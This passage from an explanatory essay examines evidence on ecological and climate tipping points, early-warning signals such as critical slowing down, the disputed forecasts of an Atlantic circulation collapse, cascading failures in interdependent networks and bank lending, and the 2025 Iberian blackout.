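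Dai and colleagues also gave some of the cultures one day of very salty food, at dilution factors from 250 to 825. Those at low factors recovered and those at higher ones died out, even though 825 is only about half the factor at which the yeast would have collapsed without a shock. The experiment is good evidence that resilience can disappear long before a threshold. It doesn't establish how common thresholds are, because the team chose yeast and sugar to produce one. Jeff Gore, who led the work, told MIT News that tipping was a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild, but that "it's very hard to prove that this is happening".

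In 2020, a team of ecologists pooled the results of field studies to find out how common thresholds are outside the laboratory. They used 36 sets of results from published meta-analyses, containing 4,601 measured effects. Each measurement compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing, with a similar one without it. If thresholds were common, the effects should have spread out more widely, or split into two clusters, once the pressure passed some level.

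The effects changed as the pressure grew in 23 of the 36 sets. The spread of the effects changed significantly in only eight sets, and three of those were consistent with a new kind of response above a threshold. Those three covered mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of soil microbes under fertiliser. None of the 36 sets split into two clusters. Most commonly, harm increased gradually with wide variation, and some very large effects appeared even under weak pressure.

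The absence of clusters is weaker evidence than it looks. When the ecologists added a moderate amount of noise to artificial data, their test for clusters failed to detect thresholds that were present. Four other researchers objected in 2021 that pooling also hides thresholds because they lie at different levels in different places. If each of 100 lakes turned murky all at once, but at its own level of pollution, a graph of all 100 would slope smoothly. The critics pointed to many well-documented shifts in particular ecosystems, and to experiments in which people who knew that a threshold existed became more cautious even without knowing where it was.

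The original team agreed that thresholds exist, but replied that scientists seldom publish a study whose only finding is that an ecosystem has no threshold, so nobody can tell whether the documented cases are a small part of the total or nearly all of it. They also doubted that thresholds make people cautious in practice, since governments can treat a limit as a target. When fisheries scientists give governments a range of safe catches, they tend to set quotas near the top of it. The evidence from both sides doesn't justify assuming that an unfamiliar ecosystem has a threshold, or ruling one out because pooled data look smooth.

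For ecosystems that have already shifted, there is some evidence about speed. Cooper, Willcock and Dearing (2020), in *Regime shifts occur disproportionately faster in larger ecosystems*, collected 42 observed shifts, 25 of them in the sea, 13 in fresh water and 4 on land. They compared the area of each ecosystem with the time it took to change, and found that the time grows roughly as

duration ∝ area^0.221.

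An ecosystem ten times as large therefore takes about 1.7 times as long to shift, and one a thousand times as large about 4.6 times as long. The formula gives 49 years (range 10 to 260) for an area the size of the Amazon rainforest and 15 years (range 5 to 50) for one the size of the Caribbean's coral reefs.

Cooper and colleagues found that large ecosystems took longer to collapse than small ones, but not as much longer as their size would lead people to expect, so they collapsed faster only per square kilometre. Kemp (2023) writes in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* that larger and more complex ecosystems appear to collapse more rapidly, which is the opposite of what Cooper and colleagues found in calendar time.

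The sample also favours quick changes, because Cooper and colleagues searched for terms such as "abrupt shift" and "tipping point" and included only cases with a clear change from one state to another. A forest that thinned out over four centuries would probably not have qualified. They measured each duration from the first clear departure from the earlier trend, which leaves out any slow erosion beforehand. Area accounts for only about half of the variation in the logarithm of duration, and four land systems are a weak basis for an estimate about the Amazon.

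The 42 ecosystems also may not all have tipped. Cooper and colleagues counted large, persistent changes whether or not a feedback drove them, and *A spatial regime shift from predator to prey dominance* notes that only some such shifts involve feedbacks that lock in the new state. The figures are therefore better evidence about how long a recognised ecological shift lasts than about tipping.

Slow tipping also makes warnings hard to check. In 2020 Cooper and colleagues cited growing evidence that the Amazon might reach a system-wide tipping point as soon as 2021. Most of the forest is still standing, but if its collapse would take half a century, that is little evidence of whether it has passed the tipping point.

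### Could the whole planet tip?

In 2012 the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky and colleagues argued in Nature that the global ecosystem might be approaching a tipping point. They reasoned that it could shift abruptly and irreversibly when pressure crosses a threshold, as local ecosystems can. By then people had converted about 43 per cent of the land to farms and towns, and small-scale studies suggested that once people have altered more than half of a landscape, the rest can change too.

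The ecologist Barry Brook and colleagues replied in 2013, in Trends in Ecology & Evolution, that local tipping points do not add up to a global one. The world's land ecosystems would tip together only if they faced similar pressures and responded in similar ways, or if they were connected strongly enough for a collapse on one continent to spread to the others. Brook and colleagues thought neither condition held. Farming, hunting and climate affect regions differently, deserts and rainforests respond in different ways, and oceans separate the continents. The researchers expected fairly smooth change at the global scale.

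Suppose the 100 lakes have thresholds spread evenly over pollution levels from 1 to 100. Each lake changes abruptly, but the region declines gradually, losing one lake for every unit of pollution. If all the thresholds lie between 49 and 51, almost nothing happens for a long time, and then all the lakes turn murky at nearly the same pollution level. Lakes with spread-out thresholds can also collapse together if each murky lake pollutes the next one enough to tip it, much as each rioter in Granovetter's crowd brings in another. The case for a planetary tipping point therefore needs evidence that thresholds are bunched together or that regions are closely linked, which even a long list of local collapses does not provide.

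Brook and colleagues have the stronger argument about ecosystems on land. Their objection applies less to the climate, because ice sheets, oceans and forests largely share the pressure of warming. Kemp mentions the "Hothouse Earth" hypothesis that fairly small warming could lock the world into much higher temperatures. But these parts of the climate have different thresholds, and Lohmann describes the strength of the links between them as highly uncertain. Some links are stabilising. For example, a weaker Atlantic circulation would cool the area around Greenland and slow the melting of its ice.

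The estimates that Armstrong McKay and colleagues published in 2022 show how widely the thresholds and timescales vary:

| Part of the climate system | Warming at the threshold (range) | Time to change (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1–2) | About 10 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1–3) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) |
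| Amazon rainforest | 3.5°C (2–6) | 100 years (50–200) |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4°C (1.4–8) | 50 years (15–300) |

According to Kemp, six of the 16 parts of the climate in that assessment are likely to tip at between 1.5 and 2°C of warming. Even if all six crossed their thresholds in the same decade, their effects would arrive over periods ranging from years to millennia. The change would be very serious and partly irreversible, but it would not look like a single collapse.

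Newer estimates put some of the thresholds at lower levels of warming. The Global Tipping Points report of 2025 puts the threshold for warm-water coral reefs at about 1.2°C, with a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Since the world has warmed by about 1.4°C, the report concludes that the reefs are passing their tipping point. For the Amazon, the report considers deforestation as well as warming and gives a much lower threshold than the one in the table.

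The climate scientist Robert Kopp and colleagues argued in Nature Climate Change in 2024 that the phrase "tipping point" does more harm than good. They say it lumps together very different processes and encourages people to confuse political targets, such as 1.5°C, with physical thresholds. They also doubt that such uncertain and abstract dangers move people to act. The ecologists who pooled the field studies similarly worried that people watching for a dramatic shift will overlook gradual damage, or will dismiss the warnings when no shift comes. Defenders of the phrase can answer that it draws attention to something real, since hysteresis makes some losses far harder to reverse than to prevent. But the critics have a good case on the question of speed, because coral reefs and the Greenland ice sheet both have tipping points, yet the ice sheet would take about a thousand times as long to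 collapse.

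## Can warning signals tell abrupt from gradual change in advance?

Two fisheries with similar average catches may recover from a bad season at different speeds if only one is close to a threshold. As a stable state loses its stability, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which mathematicians call critical slowing down. Researchers look for statistical traces of this slowing, known as early-warning signals, in the fluctuations of catches, temperatures and other records.

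### How critical slowing down works

Near the floor of its valley, a system usually returns at a speed proportional to its distance from the floor. If y is that distance, then

dy/dt = −αy + random shocks,

where α is the recovery rate. When α is 2, half of a disturbance has gone after about 0.35 units of time. When α is 0.2, the same recovery takes about 3.5 units.

Slow recovery makes the fluctuations larger, because new shocks arrive before the system has got over the old ones. If the shocks add variance at a steady rate s², and recovery removes it at a rate of 2α times the variance, the two balance when

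variance = s² ÷ 2α.

A fall in the recovery rate from 2 to 0.2 therefore raises the variance tenfold. Slow recovery also makes each reading resemble the one before more closely. The correlation between readings taken a time Δ apart, called autocorrelation, is e^(−αΔ), so for readings one unit apart it rises from 0.14 to 0.82. The formula can also be inverted, as Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues explain in *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), so researchers can calculate α from the autocorrelation measured in a record without a detailed model of the system.

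In the fold model, the recovery rate falls from 2 when m is 0 to 0.2 when m is about −0.38, just short of the fold. Most of the signal comes late, and when m is −0.2, slightly more than halfway to the fold, the variance has grown by only about half.

In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in Nature that such signals should appear before critical transitions in systems as different as lakes, climates and financial markets. The idea was attractive because people could get a warning from a record of a system even if they had no reliable model of it. Dai and colleagues found support for it in laboratory yeast cultures, where fluctuations grew larger and slower as the populations neared collapse.

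### Smooth changes give the same signal

Slowing down shows that a state is losing stability, but the state that replaces it may be very close by. Take a population that grows according to

dx/dt = rx − x²,

where r is the birth rate minus the death rate. The population settles at x = r, and its recovery rate there is also r. If rising mortality slowly pushes r down to zero, the population shrinks in step with r and there is no jump. Yet its recovery rate falls just as it does in the fold model, so with equal shocks the two systems have identical signals.

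| Recovery rate | Variance (starting value = 1) | Autocorrelation | State in the fold model | Population that shrinks smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 0.58, then a drop to −1.15 | 0 |

The same holds for the other standard ways in which a resting state loses stability. Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, notes that the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate in all of them, whether the change that follows is smooth or abrupt. Variance can also rise without an approaching loss of stability if the shocks are getting stronger. Masuda therefore tests whether the variance accelerates as theory predicts or rises in a straight line. In 100 simulated runs of a system with two stable states, the test gave a warning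 before the threshold every time. However, the earliest warnings placed the threshold much too close, and the test detects any approaching loss of stability, including those that lead to smooth change.

Some abrupt collapses have no warning signal. If a rare fire burns a sound grain store, earlier records will show no sign of it. Du Plessis and colleagues list the standard method's assumptions: a slow and steady push towards a threshold, weak and simple random shocks, plentiful data, and a simple equation that stays valid until the collapse. A collapse caused by a large shock violates the first two.

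When the pressure changes fast, a signal may appear too late. Lohmann simulated a system 10,000 times while its control parameter, the equivalent of m, moved from well before a fold to well past it in 15 units of time. The variance and autocorrelation rose steeply only just before the final collapse, long after the fold. Observers of a real system have only one record, not 10,000, and must first remove its underlying trend, which weakens the signal further. Near-identical runs of a chaotic system can also show the same signals and still end differently.

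Some researchers compare many places at one moment to avoid needing long records. On a uniform grid, growing differences between places can serve as a warning signal in place of growing fluctuations over time. But Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, simulated five spatial measures on networks that included the American power grid and a group of jazz musicians, and the measures disagreed. The same measure on the same network could rise or fall before tipping, depending on which pressure was changing. Places in an irregular network differ for reasons unrelated to instability, and those differences can hide the signal.

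### Looking for the missing information

Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning of critical transitions*, tried to separate smooth from abrupt transitions before they happen. Their simplest model is

du/dt = μu + su³,

with random shocks added. Here u is the distance from the resting state, and μ is negative as long as that state is stable. Standard signals measure only μ. The sign of s determines what follows when μ reaches zero. If s is negative, the cubic term holds u back and a new state grows smoothly out of the old one. If s is positive, the term drives u further away and the system jumps.

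Small fluctuations contain very little information about s. When u is 0.1, its cube is only 0.001. Sanders and colleagues therefore used regression to estimate μ and s together from how fast u was changing at each value, then classified the record using the estimate of s. They tested the method on 100 simulated records of each type for every combination of record length and distance from the threshold.

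Success was measured by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the probability that the method gives the abrupt record a higher score than the gradual one when one of each is picked at random. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. With records 5,000 time units long, the method was almost perfect at μ = −10. This is early enough to be useful, because random shocks became very likely to tip the abrupt systems early only at about μ = −3.5. Records of 100 to 500 units gave similar success, but only near the point where early tipping became common. With records shorter than 10 units, the score stayed below about 0.7 over most of the range, and with the very shortest it fell to 0.42.

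These requirements are hard to meet. At μ = −10 a disturbance fades in about a tenth of a time unit, so a record of 5,000 units covers some 50,000 recovery times. For an ecosystem that recovers in a month, that would be more than 4,000 years. Stronger shocks would shorten the record needed, since larger fluctuations reveal more of the cubic term, but they also make the system more likely to tip before the measurements are complete. In a second model, observing a whole area at once made much shorter records sufficient. So far the only evidence is from simulations in which Sanders and colleagues knew the form of the equation. It does establish that fluctuations contain information about the type of change ahead that standard signals leave out.

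### Tests in lakes and beehives

The best-known field test took place in two neighbouring American lakes. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues reported in Science in 2011 that they had gradually added predatory fish to one lake over three years and left the other alone. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before its food web had finished changing. However, the researchers knew what change they were causing and could compare the altered lake with the untouched one.

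Warning signals have done worse on ordinary monitoring data. In a 2023 paper in Nature Communications, Duncan O'Brien and colleagues examined plankton records from lakes around the world. They found few shifts that fitted the theory of critical transitions, and most indicators did no better than chance at predicting abrupt change. The results depended heavily on how the researchers processed the data.

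Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested the signals on temperature records from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy in 2018. They used temperature because healthy colonies keep their nests warm and steady. Sensors inside each hive recorded it every 20 minutes. Five hives had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived.

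| Trend used as a warning | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that later collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy ones. A falling average temperature was the best indicator, though it was modest. At the alarm level the researchers judged best for this indicator, the daily readings eventually set off an alarm in all five surviving hives and in only three of the five that collapsed. These scores are rough because they come from only ten hives.

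The team's three mathematical models help to explain the result. In all of them, the colony shrinks continuously to nothing as more foragers die, much like the population with the equation rx − x². The colony recovers more slowly from disturbances as it shrinks, but its falling numbers are a more direct sign of trouble. In simulations of one model, the warning signals became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of data, and a one-year record was never enough. But mite infestations can destroy a colony within one or two years.

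### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector would often give false alarms if few of the systems it monitors are in danger. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 systems are close to collapse, and that the detector identifies 80 per cent of those but also gives a false alarm for 20 per cent of the others. It raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 17 per cent of its alarms are correct.

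The test is still informative, because an alarm raises the probability of collapse from 5 per cent to 17 per cent, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 1.3 per cent. If a second test also gave an alarm, the probability would rise to about 46 per cent, provided the two tests erred independently. But tests based on variance and autocorrelation from the same record usually don't err independently, since a long spell of bad weather can raise both measures.

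Alarms set off by smooth transitions make abrupt ones even harder to predict. If another 50 of the 1,000 systems are approaching a smooth change and set off the alarm as often as those approaching an abrupt collapse, only 15 per cent of the 260 alarms precede an abrupt collapse. The share of systems near an abrupt threshold is also uncertain, and field studies of ecosystems have rarely detected thresholds.

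Historical evidence for the signals may also be biased. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching any threshold and selected those that collapsed by chance. The selected records showed warning signals unusually often. To collapse by chance, a system typically needs several pushes in the same direction, and such a run looks like slow recovery and growing variance.

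A researcher who studies only past collapses, in climate or archaeological records, can therefore find signals that would have been useless as forecasts. The mistake is to treat the share of collapsed systems that showed a signal as if it were the share of systems showing the signal that go on to collapse. The lake experiment and the bee study are more convincing than a collection of famous collapses because they included cases that survived.

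### The Atlantic overturning circulation

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), by the physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen, is the best-known attempt to predict the date of a collapse from warning signals. Because continuous monitoring of the circulation began only in 2004, they used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 to stand in for its strength. They found rising variance and autocorrelation. They then assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold under steadily growing pressure, and extrapolated to when it would lose stability. Their central estimate was 2057, with a 95 per cent interval from 2025 to 2095.

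That interval covers only the error that remains if the assumptions hold. Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in Science Advances in 2024 that the total uncertainty is too large to predict tipping times from historical data. They questioned the extrapolation, the use of a single temperature record to represent an ocean current, and the treatment of gaps in old measurements, which ships took unevenly over the decades. When they repeated the calculation with different data and different stand-ins for the current, the estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

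Lohmann adds that in several climate models the circulation's flow shows no warning signs before a collapse, so even a good proxy for the flow may be the wrong thing to monitor. In the real ocean, variability has increased in some regions and decreased in others nearby. Another objection is that ocean temperatures contain "red noise", random disturbances that last for years and can look like slow recovery.

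Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about warnings that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is approaching a tipping point. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) defends the warning. Specialists even dispute whether the circulation has weakened so far, and *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) suggests that it has not.

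In June 2026, 61 specialists from 11 countries met to discuss the possible collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation. Their workshop report, *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026), records broad agreement that the circulation will weaken as the world warms and that statistical warning signals are "not yet fit for purpose" in real-world use, partly because of false positives. About 20 years of direct measurements are too few to separate human influence from natural variation. The participants also considered the evidence for total collapses in the distant past, the main precedent for an abrupt collapse, less robust than scientists once thought. The report is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

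The circulation could still be at risk even if the warning signals are unreliable, and some estimates that rely on climate models have become more worrying. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* describes an April 2026 study that combined models with several kinds of ocean data and projected a slowdown of 43 to 59 per cent by 2100. In *Κλιματικός συναγερμός* (2026), the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf as saying that the probability of a collapse, which scientists had once put at 5 per cent, now seemed to be above 50 per cent. Other experts told Live Science that projections still differ widely between models. A slowdown of about half by 2100 could be gradual, so the projection alone doesn't show whether an abrupt change will follow.

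The speed of warming may matter as much as its amount. *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) estimates that at projected warming rates the collapse would begin at about 2.5°C, well below the 4°C of the older assessment. The world could reach 2.5°C around 2060 if it warms by about 0.29°C per decade, which is within the projected range of 0.27 to 0.36°C. If the circulation fails because it can't keep up with the warming, the usual warning signals may not apply, since they assume that conditions change slowly.

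Even a correctly detected threshold might be a poor guide to the date of collapse. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a climate assessment, cites simulations by Kim and colleagues in which the collapse came up to 1,300 years after the system crossed the threshold. With such a delay, the Ditlevsens' estimate would give the date when a very long process starts, rather than the date of the collapse itself.

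### Lohmann's dilemma

Lohmann likens relying on these signals to a catch-22. Suppose researchers find rising variance in an ocean record and prove that critical slowing down caused it. Because the signal is generic, they still don't know whether a major collapse or a minor rearrangement of currents is coming. To find out, they need a detailed model of the ocean's possible states, but the signals were supposed to make such a model unnecessary.

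Starting from a model has its own problems. A model may show which quantity slows down before a collapse, but the record of that quantity may be too short, or the real ocean may become unstable in a different way. If many models share a pattern before collapse, forecasters can use it whether or not it involves slowing down, and the generic signal then loses its special appeal. Climate scientists also can't check their method against earlier cases of tipping under human pressure, because there are none on this scale.

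Lohmann calls this view purposely pessimistic and still thinks the signals can count as one line of evidence among several. He proposes that researchers first use realistic models to work out which measurements should show a warning, then check that these measurements make sense given the feedback that would drive the collapse, and that long enough records exist. A signal in the observations would then be evidence of an approaching tipping point. He also wants realistic models to show one clear, large tipping point rather than a series of small ones. Warnings would then depend on models, but false alarms would be less likely.

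Du Plessis and colleagues consider warnings from the point of view of the person who has to act on them. They argue that the skill of a prediction with no time limit can't be measured, because the prediction can never turn out wrong. A useful warning would give the probability that a system will tip within, say, 20 years, and how uncertain that estimate is. How high the probability must be to justify action depends on the harm done by missed collapses and false alarms, so the threshold differs between users. If a precaution has no downside, people should take it without waiting for a signal.

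An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. Suppose a sea wall costs £1 million and would prevent £10 million of damage if a collapse came. At a 5 per cent risk of collapse, the expected benefit is £500,000, so the wall is not worth building. If an alarm raises the estimated risk to 17 per cent, the expected benefit is £1.7 million and the wall is worth building. Collecting data for another year might be better still, but only if a collapse would leave time to build afterwards, and the town cannot tell that from the alarm.

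## Cascading failure in interdependent systems

A town with a sound sea wall can still flood if its drainage pumps need electricity and a fault 300 kilometres away cuts the supply. The town could not foresee this from its own records, because the weakness is in the power supply it depends on. A failure that spreads from part to part like this is called a cascade. Most cascades stop after a few steps, but researchers have used simple models to work out when one will bring down the whole system.

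### Watts's window

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts applied thresholds like those in Granovetter's crowd to a network. Each node (a person, a bank or a power station) fails once a large enough fraction of its direct neighbours have failed, whereas Granovetter's rioters respond to the whole crowd.

Suppose every node has a threshold of 18 per cent, meaning that it fails once at least that share of its neighbours has failed. A node with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent, but a node with six survives a single failure, because one in six is about 17 per cent. Watts calls a node with k neighbours and a threshold φ "vulnerable" if φ ≤ 1/k and "stable" if φ is larger, according to the summary in *Local cascades induced global contagion*.

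One failure can start a very large cascade if it tends to reach more than one further node at each step. If z is the average number of links and p(k) is the share of nodes with k links, a link followed at random leads to a node with k links with probability kp(k)/z. That node has k − 1 other links along which the failure can continue, provided the node is vulnerable. The condition for a large cascade is therefore

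Σ k(k − 1)p(k) ÷ z > 1, adding up only the vulnerable nodes (k ≤ 5).

For links placed at random, this holds when z is between about 1 and 5.8. Below that range, the network consists of small fragments, so a cascade soon runs out of nodes to spread to. Above it, most nodes have so many neighbours that losing one makes no difference.

Networks are most dangerous just inside the upper edge. Almost every failure there dies out at once, because stable nodes surround it. Very rarely, a failure spreads through enough vulnerable nodes that the stable ones begin to lose several neighbours each, and then nearly the whole network fails. Such a network could survive a thousand shocks and then collapse after one no larger than the others. A long record of small, contained failures is therefore weak evidence of safety. Near the lower edge, cascades of every size occur, so the medium-sized ones give some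 idea of what a large one would be like.

### One network and two

Watts's nodes all belong to one network. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues studied two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them, which in turn need electricity.

In a model of two interdependent networks, one of power stations and one of computers, each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the core, the largest connected cluster in its own network. Removing some power stations at random disconnects others from the core. The computers that depend on any of these stations fail, which disconnects more computers from their own core. The partner stations of those computers then fail too.

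A single network breaks up quite differently. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial damage, k the average number of links and S the share of all nodes in the core. A node is in the core if it survived and at least one of its links leads there, so

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

With two networks, a node needs a link to the core in both, and the bracket is squared:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

When S is very small, the bracket is close to kS. The first equation then becomes S ≈ pkS, which allows the core to shrink smoothly to nothing as p falls to 1/k. The second becomes S ≈ pk²S². Because S² is far smaller than S when S is tiny, a tiny core cannot persist, and the core must collapse while it is still large. Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that this happens at p = 2.4554/k, when the core contains a fraction 1.2564/k of the nodes.

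With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps some core until only 25 per cent of its nodes remain. The dependent pair loses its core when 61.4 per cent remain, and the core drops from 31.4 per cent of the nodes to zero. Solving the two equations gives these values:

| Nodes removed | Core of a single network | Common core of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 96% |
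| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The common core shrinks faster and faster before it vanishes, so *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) classifies the change as a hybrid of a continuous transition and a jump. The jump may be slow because, as in Granovetter's model, the stages of a cascade can last any length of time.

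Close to the threshold, even a complete description of the damage may not determine the outcome. In simulations with 128,000 nodes and damage just past the calculated threshold, some pairs of networks kept a core and others broke up completely. The cascades stayed at a nearly constant size for many stages before the final break-up, much as a system just past a fold bifurcation stays for a while near where its stable state used to be.

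A single network with a few very well-connected hubs is good at surviving random failures, because the hubs hold it together. But when two networks depend on each other, a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links per node, dependent networks were more fragile when the number of links varied more from node to node.

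Partial dependence is less dangerous than full dependence. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models networks in which some nodes can function without a partner. Suppose every computer needs a power station, but only some power stations need a computer. As stations fail, the core of the computer network disappears suddenly if more than about 21 per cent of stations need a computer, and shrinks continuously to nothing if fewer do. At that threshold, with four links per node, the core lasts until 54 per cent of the stations have gone, compared with 39 per cent under full dependence. Failures still pass back and forth between weakly coupled networks, so a cascade can produce a gradual decline.

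Geography may remove this protection. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) models two square grids in which nodes link only to near neighbours. In this model, any degree of dependence between the grids makes the collapse abrupt. A single such grid keeps its core until about 41 per cent of its nodes have failed, while two fully dependent grids collapse when about 17 per cent fail in each. Real power grids have mostly local links and some long lines, so neither model fits them exactly.

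Both models also assume that a node cut off from the core stops working. But engineers can sometimes run a disconnected part of a power grid on its own, and a hospital with a generator can do without the grid for a while. The models are good evidence that mutual dependence *can* turn a gradual break-up into a sudden one. To apply their thresholds to a particular country, someone would have to measure how many parts of its infrastructure have no substitute for what they depend on.

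### When links share losses

In the examples so far, links between systems have mostly spread failures, but they can also divide a loss into shares small enough that no system fails. Lending between banks is the best-studied case.

Imagine ten banks with £10 million of capital each. One of them makes a loss. Its own capital absorbs the first £10 million, and the rest falls on the banks that lent to it. A bank that uses up its capital fails and passes any remaining loss to its own lenders, and whatever the banks can't absorb falls on lenders outside. The number of failures depends on who lent to whom:

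| Loss at the first bank | Each bank borrows from one other, in a ring | Each bank borrows equally from all the others | Two separate groups of five, sharing equally within each |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25 million | 2 fail | 1 fails | 1 fails |
| £55 million | 5 fail | 1 fails | 5 fail |
| £120 million | 10 fail | 10 fail | 5 fail |

Full sharing is best when the loss is £55 million, because each of the other nine banks loses only £5 million, but when the loss is £120 million, each of them loses about £12 million and they all fail. The economist Daron Acemoglu and colleagues proved a general version of this result in the American Economic Review in 2015. Dense lending makes a financial system more stable under small shocks, but beyond a certain size of shock, the densest networks are among the least stable, and networks with only weak links between groups do better.

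Separate groups are an example of modularity, which works like a firebreak. The table also shows its drawback, since the £55 million loss destroys five banks, four of which would have survived in a larger pool. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May argued in Nature in 2011 for a more modular banking system, partly by analogy with ecosystems. They also warned that each bank can make itself safer by diversifying, but that the banks can then end up holding much the same assets. Modularity doesn't help in that case, because a fall in the price of those assets hits every group at once.

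The example leaves out unequal debts and hurried asset sales by failing banks, both of which make real contagion worse. A bank with ten borrowers may still depend heavily on one of them. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (Hurd and Gleeson, 2012) extends Watts's model to allow for unequal debts, with financial networks in mind. Hurried sales can increase total losses as losses spread, because they push down the prices of what other banks hold.

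Links between systems may strengthen under stress. *Managing systemic risk through transformative change* (Hochrainer-Stigler, Deubelli-Hwang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hurricanes in the United States or the Caribbean that make insurance scarcer and more expensive in Europe. European governments then have to bear more of the cost of their own disasters, so a hurricane and a European flood, once largely unrelated, now drain the same budgets. If dependence grows in a crisis, a system that would break up gradually in normal times could become dependent enough to break up suddenly, and measurements of the links from a quiet year would not reveal this.

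### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their mains electricity. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official inquiry by European grid operators and regulators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage.

Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down. Many Spanish generators were absorbing it that day, but safety devices disconnect a generator if the voltage gets too high. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage further and set off more disconnections.

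The half hour before the blackout had been uneasy. Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes, and operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and connecting more lines within Spain. As Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports, these measures worked but also raised the voltage. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe. It then began to climb as some wind and solar plants reduced their output and small generators dropped out. The rest took 27 seconds:

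| Time | Seconds after the first large disconnection | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | 20 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers to save the grid |
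| 12:33:21 | 24 | Safety devices cut the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | 27 | The last link to France stops and the whole system collapses |

The three large disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts. Digital Substation reports that Spain eventually lost 25,638 megawatts of demand, so the first losses were about 8 per cent of the final loss.

The emergency systems worked as designed but did not stop the cascade. Engineers had built them mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, but this cascade began with high voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that in the panel's simulations, adding inertia (the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning machinery provides) would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

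Most of the causes were slow and visible. Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, the level at which some generators could disconnect. Wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power to the voltage, and some conventional plants supplied less voltage control than the rules required. Staff had to manually switch on the devices that could have lowered the voltage. An engineer could have found every one of these weaknesses years earlier, but could not have used them to predict the date of the blackout. An incident in south-eastern Europe in 2024 had similar causes.

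The failure had little effect on the rest of Europe. France lost about 7 megawatts of demand, and one of its nuclear plants shut down. Cutting the lines between France and Spain kept the failure from spreading further, but it also deprived Iberia of its neighbours' support when it was most needed.

### From a sudden failure to a lasting one

Recovery began within minutes. ENTSO-E (2025) records that operators re-energised a first line from France at 12:44 and the link to Morocco at 13:04, while hydroelectric plants able to start without outside power began restoring the Spanish grid. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00. Spain's recovery took about fifteen and a half hours, roughly 2,000 times as long as the 27-second collapse.

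Even so, the grid recovered quickly compared with the cod of the Northwest Atlantic. The blackout left the power stations largely intact, engineers knew how to restart them, and the neighbouring grids still worked. Attempts to restart from within failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, so operators had to restore power there from adjoining areas. The links that can spread a failure also allow power to be restored from outside, which is an argument against cutting every link to prevent cascades.

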